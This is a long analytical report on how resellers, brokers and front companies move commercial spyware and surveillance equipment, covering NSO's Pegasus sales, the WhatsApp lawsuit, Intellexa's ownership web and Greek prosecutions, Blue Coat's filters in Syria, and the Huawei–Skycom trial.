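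This concealment differs from an ordinary diversion case, which involves a false end user. Here the government agency knew what it was getting, and NSO would have had to know which country it was supplying before it could apply for a licence. The people most likely to be misled were outside the deal: auditors, legislators, journalists and, later, the people whose phones the agencies might have broken into. A misleading product description can also keep a contract from turning up when someone later searches procurement records for spyware.

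Much of this became public only after a change of government, when later administrations released some of the documents as part of a transparency effort. Hackers leaked others, and researchers traced the links between the people behind the companies. The first edition of the Council's own database, published in 2024, included none of the ten. It listed only two resellers worldwide, RCS Lab and VASTech, both known from the Hacking Team leak. The rise from two to twelve or more in a year reflects how researchers find resellers more than how many exist.

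The Mexican documents have their own bias, because a new administration has much more interest in embarrassing its predecessor than in publishing its own contracts. The documents are good evidence of how agencies bought Pegasus under earlier presidents, but they can't reliably establish how common the practice is now or how Mexico compares with countries that have released nothing.

### Poland's purchase through MATIC

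Poland's Central Anticorruption Bureau bought Pegasus through a reseller called MATIC, which marked up the price by nearly $1.5 million, according to the Atlantic Council. People in the trade told the Council that each broker who resells an exploit typically adds 10 to 15%. Infraloks's fee in Ghana was more than twice that rate. The comparison is loose, because a Pegasus reseller may also provide training and support, or serve as a local company for the agency to pay.

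A large markup can pay for real work or for secrecy, or it can be a way of moving public money into private hands, as the prosecution alleged in Ghana. The markup alone is not enough to tell which, and in Poland the size of the fee is the best-documented part of MATIC's role.

The Council argues that markups make the most capable spyware too expensive for smaller states and agencies. That may be right for a buyer with a fixed budget, but officials in Ghana paid the higher price with money taken from an agency that had no use for the spyware.

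### Diversion and misuse are different failures

Pegasus can be used against the wrong people in two ways. A government that Israel would refuse could obtain it by having someone else, such as a front company, place the order. Or a government that Israel has approved could buy it openly and then use it on journalists and opposition politicians. A front company contributes little in the second case, because the seller, the licensing officials and the buyer all know who the customer is.

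In Ghana, Mexico and Poland, Pegasus went to state bodies, and the records contain no sign that Israel had refused sales to any of the three countries. Ghana's purchase came closest to diversion, because the contract named the telecoms regulator but the equipment apparently went to the security services. But both belonged to the same government, and an Israeli official willing to license Pegasus for Ghana would presumably have preferred the security services as the user.

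News reports later named Polish dissidents among the targets of Pegasus. If the anti-corruption bureau targeted them, MATIC's involvement does not explain why, since the bureau could have chosen the same targets after buying directly from NSO. Better checks on resellers would have saved Poland some money and perhaps left a clearer paper trail, but they would not have changed how the bureau used Pegasus.

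Intermediaries may still make misuse easier by hiding the purchase from anyone at home who could object. A legislature cannot set rules for a surveillance system it does not know the government has. This argument is plausible and fits the Mexican contracts well, but it concerns weak domestic oversight. Export controls are concerned with whether the customer is the one named on the licence, and in these cases it could have been.

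### The Entity List designation and a purchase under a cover name

On 3 November 2021 BIS announced that it was adding NSO and another Israeli spyware company, Candiru, to the Entity List because foreign governments had misused their spyware. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), both companies had supplied spyware to governments that used it to target officials, journalists, businesspeople, activists, academics and embassy workers. Some of those governments had pursued dissidents beyond their own borders. The announcement does not allege that NSO sold through front companies or lied about its customers.

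The listing requires a license for everything subject to US export rules, with a presumption that applications will be denied. An NSO spokesperson said the company was "dismayed" and would seek a reversal, according to The Market Online.

On 8 November 2021, five days after the announcement, an American contractor signed a contract to buy Landmark, an NSO product that tracks the location of mobile phones. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that the contractor was Riva Networks, a small New Jersey company, and that it had signed as "Cleopatra Holdings". The White House said it had known nothing about the deal. The FBI investigated and found that it was itself the agency behind the deal. According to the newspaper's second report, in July 2023, the bureau said that it had given Riva phone numbers in Mexico to locate, that Riva had misled it about how it was doing so, and that the bureau's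 director had ended the contract after learning the truth.

On the FBI's account, the middleman hid the seller from the customer, the reverse of the usual arrangement. This account is hard to verify. It is also a little harder to accept because the FBI had used the same contractor and the same cover name two years earlier to buy a copy of Pegasus for testing, so it knew that Riva did business with NSO. Still, the officials who wanted the phones located may not have known what their colleagues had bought, or Riva may not have told them.

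The purchase did not necessarily break the export rules. The Entity List restricts what people may send to a listed company but does not in itself forbid buying from it or investing in it. The Atlantic Council points out that an American firm, Integrity Partners, invested in Candiru in early 2025, more than three years after Candiru was listed.

### What WhatsApp's lawsuit revealed about NSO's control

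Spyware companies usually answer accusations of misuse by saying that the customer runs the system. In May 2019, attackers used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calling to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices. WhatsApp sued NSO that October, and the case tested how far NSO's customers ran Pegasus themselves.

The judge, Phyllis Hamilton, ruled in WhatsApp's favour in December 2024, before any trial. The case depended partly on a machine called the WhatsApp Installation Server, which sent messages through WhatsApp's network to put Pegasus on a target's phone. Hamilton found that this server, which she attributed to NSO, had sent messages through WhatsApp's computers in California 43 times that May (Rijo, 2026, *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*). She held that NSO had broken federal and state computer crime laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. NSO was answerable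 for the delivery system it had supplied, even if a government had chosen the targets.

NSO's public statements also suggest that it kept some control after a sale. It repeatedly said that Pegasus could not be used on phones with American numbers or phones inside the United States. A seller can promise that only if it builds the limit into its customers' systems and they cannot remove it. In December 2021, news reports identified US embassy staff in Uganda as the first American officials known to have been targeted. The reports do not disprove NSO's claim, because the staff could have been using foreign numbers.

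In May 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages. The judge considered the punitive damages excessive, as Kovacs (2025) reported in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*. In October, she limited them to nine times the compensation, or about $4.0 million, which brought the final judgment to $4,447,190.

She also issued a permanent injunction, which NSO has fought much harder than the damages. It forbids NSO to develop, use or sell any technology that interacts with WhatsApp, "whether directly or through a third party, intermediary, or proxy", so NSO cannot get around it by passing the work to a reseller. The order also requires the company to destroy the code it already has and disable its customers' access. The requirement to disable access suggests that NSO could cut customers off, but it is weaker evidence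 of how often NSO had done so voluntarily or how quickly it could.

NSO told the court that the injunction could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It also argued that the order would keep the US government from using its products, CyberScoop reported. The judge refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal, in part because NSO had not shown that it was likely to win (Mealey's, *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit*, 2025). The appeal went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Committee to Protect Journalists and ten other organisations filed a brief there supporting the injunction on 20 May 2026 (CPJ, 2026).

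### The failed contempt motion of 2026

WhatsApp soon accused NSO of breaking the order. The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) reported on 8 June that Meta was asking the court to hold NSO in contempt over new attempts to trick WhatsApp users into clicking malicious links. WhatsApp attributed 23 new accounts to NSO.

Its evidence was a written statement by one Meta investigator, Andrew Blaich. He said that the accounts had technical and behavioural features that Meta had previously linked to NSO's testing, including how they were registered and their connections to infrastructure that NSO was known to control. He gave no further details. WhatsApp feared that explaining how it recognised NSO's accounts would help NSO and other spyware companies avoid detection.

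Judge Hamilton rejected WhatsApp's motion to hold NSO in contempt on 16 October. Contempt requires "clear and convincing evidence", and she could not assess a conclusion without the facts behind it. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) quotes her as saying that WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" by limiting the detail. The injunction remains in force, and she did not find that NSO had obeyed it.

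Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, told Smalley that demanding such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". That probably overstates the risk, since WhatsApp won the main case with evidence it was willing to produce. But other companies have faced the same problem. Apple dropped its lawsuit against NSO in September 2024 because it did not want to risk exposing its security information. Courts can order a spyware company to stay away from a platform, and can extend the order to its intermediaries, but someone then has to prove who was behind a particular account. That is harder when an intermediary is involved, and the best evidence is often the information the platform most wants to keep secret.

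Spyware targets who sued NSO have had less success than WhatsApp. On 30 September 2026 the federal district court in northern California dismissed a suit against NSO by journalists from El Faro, a Central American news organisation. An appeals court had set aside an earlier dismissal. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the journalists, says in *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* that they intend to appeal again.

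### American owners and the campaign to leave the Entity List

NSO's finances deteriorated badly after the 2021 listing. Its lenders, who were owed roughly $500 million, took control and in March 2023 transferred the shares to a Luxembourg company belonging to Omri Lavie, an NSO co-founder. In 2025 a group of American investors led by Robert Simonds, a Hollywood producer, agreed to buy NSO. CTech, an Israeli business news site, put the price at several tens of millions of dollars. The sale needed approval from the Israeli defence ministry's export control agency.

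NSO confirmed that US investors had acquired a controlling stake. Its spokesman said that the headquarters would stay in Israel and that the defence ministry would continue to supervise the company, according to heise online's *US investors take over spyware manufacturer NSO Group*. The change of ownership therefore does not change the licensing of Pegasus. American ownership does not take NSO off the Entity List either, because BIS listed the company for its conduct.

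NSO's new owners want the restrictions on the company lifted. They appointed David Friedman, President Trump's former bankruptcy lawyer and later his ambassador to Israel, as chairman. Kabri reports in *Former US ambassador to Israel named chair of spyware firm NSO Group* that executives hope the sale will help lift the restrictions and let NSO resume business in the United States. According to Tech Policy Press, Friedman has promised to recruit American police forces as customers. It also reports at least $7.6 million in lobbying fees between 2020 and 2024.

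Summer Lee, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to the commerce secretary in May 2026 to ask what the administration had discussed with Friedman and whether federal agencies were using NSO's spyware or planned to. Her office's press release, *Rep. Summer Lee Demands Answers from Dept. of Commerce* (2026), notes that NSO had argued in court that American law enforcement or intelligence agencies would foreseeably use Pegasus. NSO made that prediction to support a legal argument, and it does not show that any agency had signed a contract.

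NSO remains on the Entity List. BIS did not add or remove any names in the first half of 2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier.

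## Company registers and interviews: the middlemen of the spyware market

Leaks and lawsuits tend to expose one spyware seller at a time. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, has tried to map the wider market in a dataset called Mythical Beasts. The dataset draws mainly on company registers and published investigations. In late 2025 the think tank also interviewed people in the trade, because public records contain little about middlemen.

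### How Mythical Beasts counts the market

*Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (Roberts, Herr and colleagues, 2024) started with the vendors that had received the most attention from Amnesty International, Citizen Lab, the Carnegie Endowment and the press. A vendor qualified if it openly advertised spyware, if journalists or researchers had described it as selling spyware, or if court records or leaks contained evidence of the product. The team then looked up each vendor in company registers and commercial databases, and added the owners, investors, subsidiaries and suppliers it found. It required at least two open sources for every entity.

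The first edition covered 435 entities in 42 countries from 1992 to 2023. Only 49 were spyware vendors. Another 179 were individuals, 95 were investors, and the rest were subsidiaries, holding companies, suppliers and business partners.

The 2025 edition has 561 entities in 46 countries and runs through 2024. The Atlantic Council added 130 entities, of which 43 were new that year. The other 87 existed earlier but the first edition missed them, so most of the increase comes from better searching. The total also includes some companies that may no longer operate, because the researchers counted a company as active if they found neither signs of activity in 2024 nor a record of closure.

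Resellers and brokers are almost certainly under-counted. The 2025 edition's summary mentions seven new ones, but its discussion identifies ten in Mexico alone. A company register lists directors and sometimes shareholders, but not sales contracts. A search that starts from a vendor may therefore find a reseller the vendor owns. It probably won't find an independent reseller working under contract unless that reseller appears in a leak, as RCS Lab and VASTech did.

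Registers also vary greatly in quality. Those in Britain and the Czech Republic show a company's former names, officers and investment history. The Atlantic Council found little or nothing useful in those of Israel, India, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and the British Virgin Islands. Name changes make the search harder. Roberts and colleagues found that a name in their dataset lasted 4.5 years on average, and that about a third of holding companies had changed their names. Candiru, the Israeli vendor on the Entity List, had changed its name four times in nine years and was legally called Saito Tech.

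### What people in the trade said about middlemen

For its March 2026 study of intermediaries, the Atlantic Council held online roundtables on 13 November and 16 December 2025 and interviewed some people individually. The participants, all anonymous, included senior staff of companies that develop hacking tools, security researchers, and brokers who had arranged sales to governments. They could describe deals that never appear in a register, but readers cannot check their accounts, and brokers have an interest in presenting brokers as useful.

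The study treats brokers and resellers separately, but either may belong to the vendor or work for it under contract. The researchers could not determine whether ownership by the vendor affects how far spyware spreads.

Researchers concluded that middlemen widen the spyware market. A middleman can make the sale when export controls or a trade ban prevent a vendor from selling in a country, or when the vendor doesn't want its name on the deal. Brokers also save vendors time by finding exploits for them, and some resellers provide servers or help the customer operate the product.

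Middlemen also raise prices. The 10 to 15% that each broker typically adds to the price of an exploit compounds with every sale. If a researcher sells an exploit for $1 million and it then goes through three onward sales, the final price is:

- at 10% each time, $1 million × 1.10³ = $1.33 million
- at 15% each time, $1 million × 1.15³ = $1.52 million

The three sales therefore add 33 to 52% to the price. The study calls the evidence for price increases anecdotal, and the percentages apply to exploits, not complete spyware systems.

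Higher prices may deter an agency that could have bought directly for less. But if no vendor will deal openly with a government, a middleman lets it buy spyware it could not otherwise get, even if the markup is 52%.

Roundtable participants complained that brokers chase the same few exploits, mainly for iPhones and Android phones, and sometimes sell the same exploit to several vendors. If Apple or Google fixes the bug that exploit uses, several spyware products can stop working at once.

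### QuaDream's reseller in Cyprus

QuaDream, an Israeli company founded in 2016 by two former NSO employees and a former military official, made phone spyware called Reign. In 2017 it set up InReach Technologies in Cyprus, an EU member state. A 2020 dispute between the two companies went to court, and the case revealed InReach's purpose to outsiders.

Sources differ on InReach's purpose. Roberts and colleagues cite a court filing in which QuaDream said it had created InReach solely to promote its products within the European Union. According to the Atlantic Council's 2026 study, InReach was to promote them "outside of Israel". The study adds that the aim was to bypass EU export controls, but the words it quotes refer only to promotion. InReach could have been an ordinary regional sales office by QuaDream's account, but by the study's account it was a way of avoiding the law.

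Using a Cypriot reseller would not by itself have exempted QuaDream from Israeli law, since sending spyware from Israel to Cyprus is still an export. But if the paperwork named only InReach, it could have been harder for Israeli officials to identify the eventual customer. The court filing is evidence of why QuaDream created InReach, but not of any particular sale. QuaDream reportedly decided to close in 2023 after Citizen Lab exposed its spyware, though it was still on the Israeli register a year later.

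### Bangladesh's purchases of Israeli technology

Bangladesh bans direct trade with Israel. According to the Atlantic Council, it got around its own ban in 2018 by acquiring Israeli-made surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand.

In 2021, Passitora, a reseller in the Intellexa group, sold surveillance technology to a broker, Toru Group Limited, which supplied it to Bangladesh. The study describes Toru as a Swiss company operating from the British Virgin Islands. If Passitora's paperwork named only Toru as the customer, a licensing official would have seen a sale to a Swiss company and would have had to ask where the goods were going next.

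The purchase may have been interception equipment, since Passitora, under its earlier name WiSpear, specialised in intercepting Wi-Fi. The study does not identify the technology as Predator, Intellexa's spyware.

It is also unclear which country should have licensed the export. The Atlantic Council's *Markets matter*, a 2024 study of Intellexa, traces Passitora through the Cypriot company register, while Roberts and colleagues list Passitora among companies based in Israel. If Passitora was Israeli, Toru gave Bangladesh a non-Israeli seller to deal with. If it was Cypriot, Bangladesh already had a non-Israeli seller, and Toru may have served mainly to hide Intellexa's involvement.

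### Who owned Intellexa

Intellexa is a group of companies with overlapping owners. It has reportedly sold spyware to customers in at least eleven countries, including Egypt, Germany, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. Its Predator spyware can turn on a phone's microphone and camera and copy its files and messages. Predator usually infects a phone when the target opens a link, though some versions can do so by tampering with the phone's internet connection.

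*Markets matter* reconstructs how the group formed. Tal Dilian, a former commander of an Israeli military intelligence unit, founded WiSpear in 2013. In 2018 WiSpear bought Cytrox, a company in North Macedonia that had developed Predator. Senpai, an Israeli company that analyses data from infected phones, joined in 2019.

Intellexa S.A., the Greek company in the group, followed in 2020. A business directory listed it under "computer systems design and related services". Outsiders had no clear account of its role until March 2024, when the US Treasury identified it as the main channel for selling Predator.

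The ownership chain above Cytrox had several links:

1. WiSpear owned Cytrox.
2. Aliada Group, in the British Virgin Islands, became WiSpear's majority owner in 2018. Dilian was one of Aliada's shareholders.
3. Miros Development Group, also in the British Virgin Islands, bought Aliada in 2020.
4. Thalestris Limited, in Ireland, bought Miros the same year. Its director was Sara Hamou, Dilian's former wife and a specialist in offshore companies.

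A Hungarian holding company and two Israeli ones also held Cytrox. Both Israeli companies changed their names in 2019, and the Atlantic Council's two 2024 reports differ on which old name matches which new one. The Council suggests the structure may have served to protect the owners' assets. The structure also put two companies from a jurisdiction with a poor register between Predator's developer and its Irish parent.

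Unlike Hacking Team, which relied on outside agents, Intellexa owned many of its intermediaries, including Passitora. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the US Treasury alleged that a company owned by Andrea Gambazzi, a Swiss national, held the distribution rights to Predator. A vendor that sells through a company it owns cannot easily claim that an unfamiliar reseller misled it about the customer.

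Official licensing did not reliably keep Predator from abusive users either. A European Parliament committee concluded that the Greek government had facilitated an export of the spyware that ended in its abuse by Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, a militia accused of war crimes.

### Deliveries through a company in Dubai

*Intellexa's Global Corporate Web*, a December 2025 report by the cybersecurity company Recorded Future, uses customs records to trace some of the goods. It identifies PULSE FZCO, a self-described cybersecurity consultancy in a Dubai free zone, as a likely front company that shipped Intellexa products. The records show three sets of deliveries in autumn 2023.

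| Recipient | Date and declared value | Evidence that a customer in the country used Predator |
|---|---|---|
| Botswana's Directorate of Intelligence and Security | October 2023; relatively low value | Activity began about a month after the delivery and continued until at least June 2025 |
| Seven Hills, an importer in Kazakhstan | October 2023; about $12.4 million | Activity in late 2023, continuing until at least August 2025 |
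| ComWorks, a mobile technology company in the Philippines | September 2023; $113,532 | A customer very probably linked to the country in 2023; later activity unclear |

The Botswana delivery is the best evidence of a sale to a particular end user, because the recipient was an intelligence agency and Predator activity followed soon after. The Kazakhstan delivery also fits such a sale well, because Seven Hills had reportedly imported surveillance equipment for the state before and the shipment's declared value is in line with the eight-figure price that the Atlantic Council reports for Predator. The value of the Philippine shipment was far too low for a complete system at that price, though the shipment could have contained parts for one.

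None of the descriptions of the goods was specific enough to confirm what was shipped. The Kazakh paperwork, for example, referred to a "hardware-software complex" for data analysis. Recorded Future also notes that its data may be incomplete and that other front companies may have shipped the rest of an order.

The link between PULSE and Intellexa is circumstantial. PULSE's website shared an IP address with the sites of known Intellexa companies, including one with Thalestris's name. Unrelated customers of a web hosting firm can share an address, so this is weak evidence alone. But a sister company, Pulse Advertise, listed the same phone number as a Czech company that had received payments from Intellexa, according to a Greek police report. Together with the deliveries to countries where Predator then appeared, the shared address and phone number make a fairly strong case.

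### US sanctions and the companies they missed

In July 2023, two months before PULSE's first recorded shipment, BIS put four Intellexa companies on the Entity List. PULSE was not one of them. The shipments did not necessarily break US rules, since the customs descriptions do not show whether the goods contained anything subject to US export controls.

In March 2024 the Treasury went further and sanctioned Dilian, Hamou and five companies, including Thalestris. The sanctions freeze their property in the United States and generally forbid Americans to do business with them. The Atlantic Council describes them as the first such sanctions against a spyware vendor. The Treasury did not sanction five other known Intellexa companies, including Passitora.

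*Notorious Predator spyware firm Intellexa hit with new US sanctions*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reports a second round of US sanctions that September. The sanctions covered five alleged senior figures and Aliada, which the US government accused of enabling tens of millions of dollars in transactions.

At the end of December 2025, the Treasury removed Hamou, Gambazzi and Merom Harpaz, an alleged senior executive, from its sanctions list but left Dilian on it. The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa* notes that the removals reversed decisions of the Biden administration. The Treasury told Reuters that the three people removed had "demonstrated measures to separate themselves" from Intellexa, according to Satter.

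Sanctions can give people a reason to leave a company, as these removals may show. The sanctions did not shut Intellexa down. In 2025 Recorded Future still detected communication between servers it attributed to Intellexa and customers in Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan, Angola and Mongolia. It saw fewer Predator servers than in 2024. Intellexa may have had less business, or it may have concealed its servers better, since it had begun hiding them behind Cloudflare, a service that sits between a website and its visitors.

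The evidence that the group responded by creating new companies is weaker. The websites of PULSE and three associated companies went live between 8 and 26 March 2024, just after the first Treasury sanctions. But PULSE was already shipping goods the previous autumn, so at least that company was not created in response to the sanctions. The safer conclusion is that Intellexa already had companies the sanctions did not name and could keep using them.

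### The criminal case in Greece

In 2022 the Greek financial journalist Thanasis Koukakis and the opposition leader Nikos Androulakis revealed that attackers had targeted their phones with Predator spyware. According to later local reports, there were more than 90 Greek targets in 2020 and 2021, including ministers and military officers. The head of EYP, the state intelligence service, lost his job over the affair.

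On 26 February 2026 a court in Athens convicted Dilian, Hamou, the former Intellexa executive Felix Bitzios and the businessman Yiannis Lavranos. Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* (2026) lists the offences as unlawfully accessing information systems, violating the privacy of communications and interfering with personal data systems. The court sentenced each defendant to 126 years and eight months, but because the offences were misdemeanours, each can serve at most eight years. It suspended the sentences pending appeal.

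All four deny the charges. Dilian said in March that he would appeal and "not be a scapegoat", according to Kiprinform's *Intellexa founder Tal Dilian to appeal Greek conviction* (2026). The Treasury took Hamou off its list on the grounds that she had distanced herself from Intellexa. That reason is compatible with a conviction over surveillance in 2020 and 2021.

Lavranos owned Krikel, a Greek security contractor. ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* (2026) describes Krikel as the buyer of Predator, while The Record treats the purchase as an allegation. If Krikel did buy it, it is important to know who used it, because a private company would have had little reason of its own to spy on ministers, generals and journalists all at once.

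In July 2024 the Greek Supreme Court cleared the intelligence services and political officials, according to Amnesty International's *Greece* (2026). Maltezou and Souliotis report that the Athens court sent the case back to prosecutors to examine more serious possible crimes, including espionage.

In July 2026, Zacharias Kesses, a lawyer for the victims, asked prosecutors to reopen the shelved investigation. *Predator Spyware Case Reopening Sought After Founder's Israeli Court Admission* (Carassava, 2026) reports that Kesses relied on an Israeli court filing in which Dilian said he had sold Predator to the Greek authorities. If that is correct, Krikel was an intermediary and the state was the customer, but it would still be unclear which agency chose the targets. Dilian also has a motive to say he sold to a government, because that sounds more legitimate than selling to a private contractor.

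Eight victims are also seeking €1 million each from Intellexa S.A. and people they link to it, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026). In November, Kesses was still arguing that evidence tied Intellexa to EYP and that prosecutors had left gaps in their inquiry, according to Dnews' *Ζαχαρίας Κεσσές «NB Daily»: «Μην κάνεις μήνυση και εδώ είμαστε»* (2026).

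### Disclosure, better registers and certification

The Atlantic Council's first proposal is a "Know Your Vendor" rule that would require brokers and resellers bidding for government work to disclose their suppliers, partners, investors, subcontractors and parent companies. The US Defense Logistics Agency already asks for the names and locations of intermediaries, but not for their owners or investors. The rule could help an agency that doesn't know whose product it is buying, as the FBI says happened when its contractor bought NSO's phone-tracking tool. It would not have stopped Bangladesh, whose government used middlemen to get around its own ban.

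The second proposal is for registers to record owners, investors, former names and predecessor companies. The Czech register shows how valuable this can be, since researchers started from Czech companies to find PULSE. However, a company that wants secrecy can incorporate elsewhere. Better British records would make British companies easier to check, but not those in the British Virgin Islands. Recorded Future also mentions the use of "unwitting directors", whose names could be registered without revealing who is in charge.

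The third proposal is voluntary certification. Brokers and resellers with a good record of disclosure and human rights assessments would get faster licensing for low-risk deals and a better chance of winning government contracts. One objection is that only those already complying would apply, since a reseller that earns its money by hiding a vendor's name has nothing to gain from a process that requires it to disclose that name. Sarah Graham, who co-wrote the study, gives this objection some support in *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026), where she says that the prospect of high profits can outweigh non-binding advice on due diligence.

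Certification could still be useful if enough governments refused to buy from anyone without it. Resellers would then lose business by staying out, though the scheme would no longer be voluntary in practice. Promising faster licensing is also risky, because a front company's main asset is a clean record, and one that got certified would face fewer questions than before. Officials would need to keep checking the end user in each sale, whether or not the reseller was certified.

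The Council wants governments to pursue these ideas through the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in February 2024 to limit the spread and misuse of commercial hacking tools. Its 2025 code of practice for states covers resellers and brokers but groups them with distributors and system integrators. Panagiotopoulos counts 27 participating states. These states could write disclosure rules into their own procurement and export laws, which, unlike the code, would bind companies.

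Even then, much of the industry would fall outside the rules. Neither Israel nor India joined the process's founding declaration, and Roberts and colleagues found that the Israeli cluster made up 43.9% of the entities in their first dataset. Israel's defence ministry still largely decides which sales those companies can make, and it does not publish the licences it grants.

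## Regulators' case files: surveillance equipment and listed AI firms

Pegasus and Predator break into individual phones, while other surveillance equipment monitors a whole network or population. An internet filter inside a provider's network can record which pages subscribers request and block some of them. Interception systems collect calls and messages as they pass through a telephone company's exchanges, and camera networks with facial recognition identify people in a crowd. Most of this equipment also has ordinary buyers. A bank can block gambling sites for its staff with the same filter that a government uses to block opposition sites for its citizens, so a false end user is easier to believe than it would be for spyware.

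### Blue Coat's filters in Syria

Blue Coat Systems, a company in Sunnyvale, California, made devices that monitor and control web traffic. The United States had banned most exports to Syria since 2004, so Blue Coat needed a licence to sell the devices there.

Around August 2010, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a man named Albuni asked a reseller in the region for Blue Coat prices. He presented himself as the general manager of ATS, a company in Damascus. The reseller passed the order to Computerlinks FZCO, a Dubai firm that was Blue Coat's authorised distributor in the Middle East. Around 29 October, Computerlinks ordered eight devices from Blue Coat, with related equipment and software. BIS alleges that the users in Syria included the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, the state telecoms company.

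According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Dubai firm fined $2.8 million for shipping Blue Coat monitoring gear*, Computerlinks made three sales of the equipment to Syria by May 2011, worth $1.4 million in total, and told Blue Coat, the California manufacturer, that the goods were going to Iraq and Afghanistan. Export Law Blog, which covers American trade rules, found the charging papers unusually detailed and took them to show a systematic effort to lie to the manufacturer. If that is right, Computerlinks knew about the Syrian buyer and removed him from the paperwork, so Blue Coat could have screened every name it received without finding a problem.

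The firms that shipped the equipment knew more than Blue Coat did. Aramex Emirates, a freight forwarder, took two of the shipments from another forwarder in the United Arab Emirates and sent them on to Syria. The staff who handled them knew the true destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found that a company-wide circular of October 2009 had told Aramex's staff, including those who handled these shipments, not to move American products to Syria. BIS reduced Aramex's penalty because the company cooperated.

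Activists, rather than export officials, found the devices. In the summer of 2011, during the Syrian uprising, a loose international group of hackers called Telecomix was probing Syrian networks and found unsecured logs from Blue Coat filters. In October it published 54 gigabytes of these logs, which showed the pages Syrian users had requested and which requests the filters had blocked. At the end of that month, Blue Coat acknowledged to The Wall Street Journal that at least 13 of its devices were working in Syria, and said it had believed they were going to an Iraqi ministry.

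The newspaper also reported that the devices had been sending automatic status messages to Blue Coat, which said it did not monitor where they came from. Computerlinks could lie about where it was sending the filters, but disguising where they connected from would have taken much more work. Blue Coat apparently could have used the messages to discover the diversion months before Telecomix did.

In April 2013 Computerlinks agreed to pay $2.8 million and submit to outside audits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2013) called this the statutory maximum for the three violations it alleged. The law then capped each fine at the greater of $250,000 or twice the transaction's value, so transactions worth $1.4 million allowed fines of up to $2.8 million.

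That is a weaker deterrent than it sounds. A distributor with a 20% margin would make $280,000 on $1.4 million of sales, a tenth of the maximum fine, so on average it would lose money only if the chance of a penalty were above one in ten. The audits and reputational damage add to the deterrent, but in this case the penalty followed a leak that BIS had no part in.

Computerlinks settled, so no court tested the allegations. BIS did not penalise Blue Coat. Blue Coat treated the settlement as vindication because it supported the company's claim that its distributor had lied. The digital rights group EFF accepted that Computerlinks had supplied Syria but thought questions remained about Blue Coat's own role. The lie explains why Blue Coat shipped the devices, but not why the company failed to notice them afterwards.

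### Huawei and Skycom

Computerlinks hid a buyer from a manufacturer, while in the Skycom case American prosecutors accused the Chinese telecoms company Huawei of hiding a seller from its banks.

Skycom Tech was registered in Hong Kong but operated mainly in Iran. In its indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Skycom functioned as Huawei's Iranian subsidiary. In 2007, Huawei's holding company owned Skycom through another subsidiary, which transferred the shares to a second entity that November. Prosecutors described that entity as a Huawei subsidiary too, so by their account Huawei still owned Skycom after the transfer.

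Reuters began to expose the arrangement in December 2012, when it reported that Skycom had offered at least €1.3 million of Hewlett-Packard equipment to Iran's largest mobile operator despite American sanctions. A month later it described Skycom's close links to Huawei, including that Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, had sat on Skycom's board. Banks wanted an explanation, because sanctions law barred them from clearing dollar payments for most business in Iran. Prosecutors said Huawei told the banks that Skycom was an independent partner, and so kept its access to dollar clearing and billions of dollars in credit. They also alleged that Huawei employees referred to Iran as "A2" and North Korea as "A9" in internal documents, according to FreightWaves' *US indictment alleges illicit Huawei exports to North Korea, Iran*.

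Huawei denied the charges and asked the court to dismiss most of them. Judge Ann Donnelly refused in July 2025, MyJoyOnline reported. She found that prosecutors had adequately alleged that Skycom "operated as Huawei's Iranian subsidiary". At that stage, she only had to decide whether the allegations, if true, would amount to crimes.

The trial opened in Brooklyn in September 2026. A Tehran-born engineer testified that Skycom had employed him on paper while he worked for Huawei on projects for the Iranian government, according to Law360's *Skycom Engineer Says Huawei Was His Real Boss In Iran*. A company register could not have shown this. Huawei's lawyers focused on payments. Law360's *Iran Money Trail Takes Center Stage At Huawei's RICO Trial* describes days of testimony on payments from Skycom, "or lack thereof", as one of the company's defences took shape. Evidence that Skycom paid Huawei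 little would have helped Huawei's case, though a parent can control a subsidiary without taking money out of it.

On 24 November the jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud, wire fraud and sanctions violations, as Freifeld reported in *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business* (2026). Jurors had heard more than 60 prosecution witnesses and 15 for the defence. Several counts concerned trade-secret theft and were unrelated to Iran. The jury acquitted Huawei of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge, and of conspiring to obstruct justice.

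Huawei says the remaining charges have no legal or factual merit. Its lawyer, Brian Heberlig, said it would appeal (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*). The judge will sentence the company on 14 September 2027, and the penalties could reach billions of dollars.

No individual stood trial. The United States dropped its case against Meng as part of a deal that let her leave Canada for China in 2021. In that deal she accepted a statement of facts according to which Huawei controlled Skycom and she had told HSBC otherwise. The account of Skycom therefore does not come only from former employees whom the defence accused of holding grudges.

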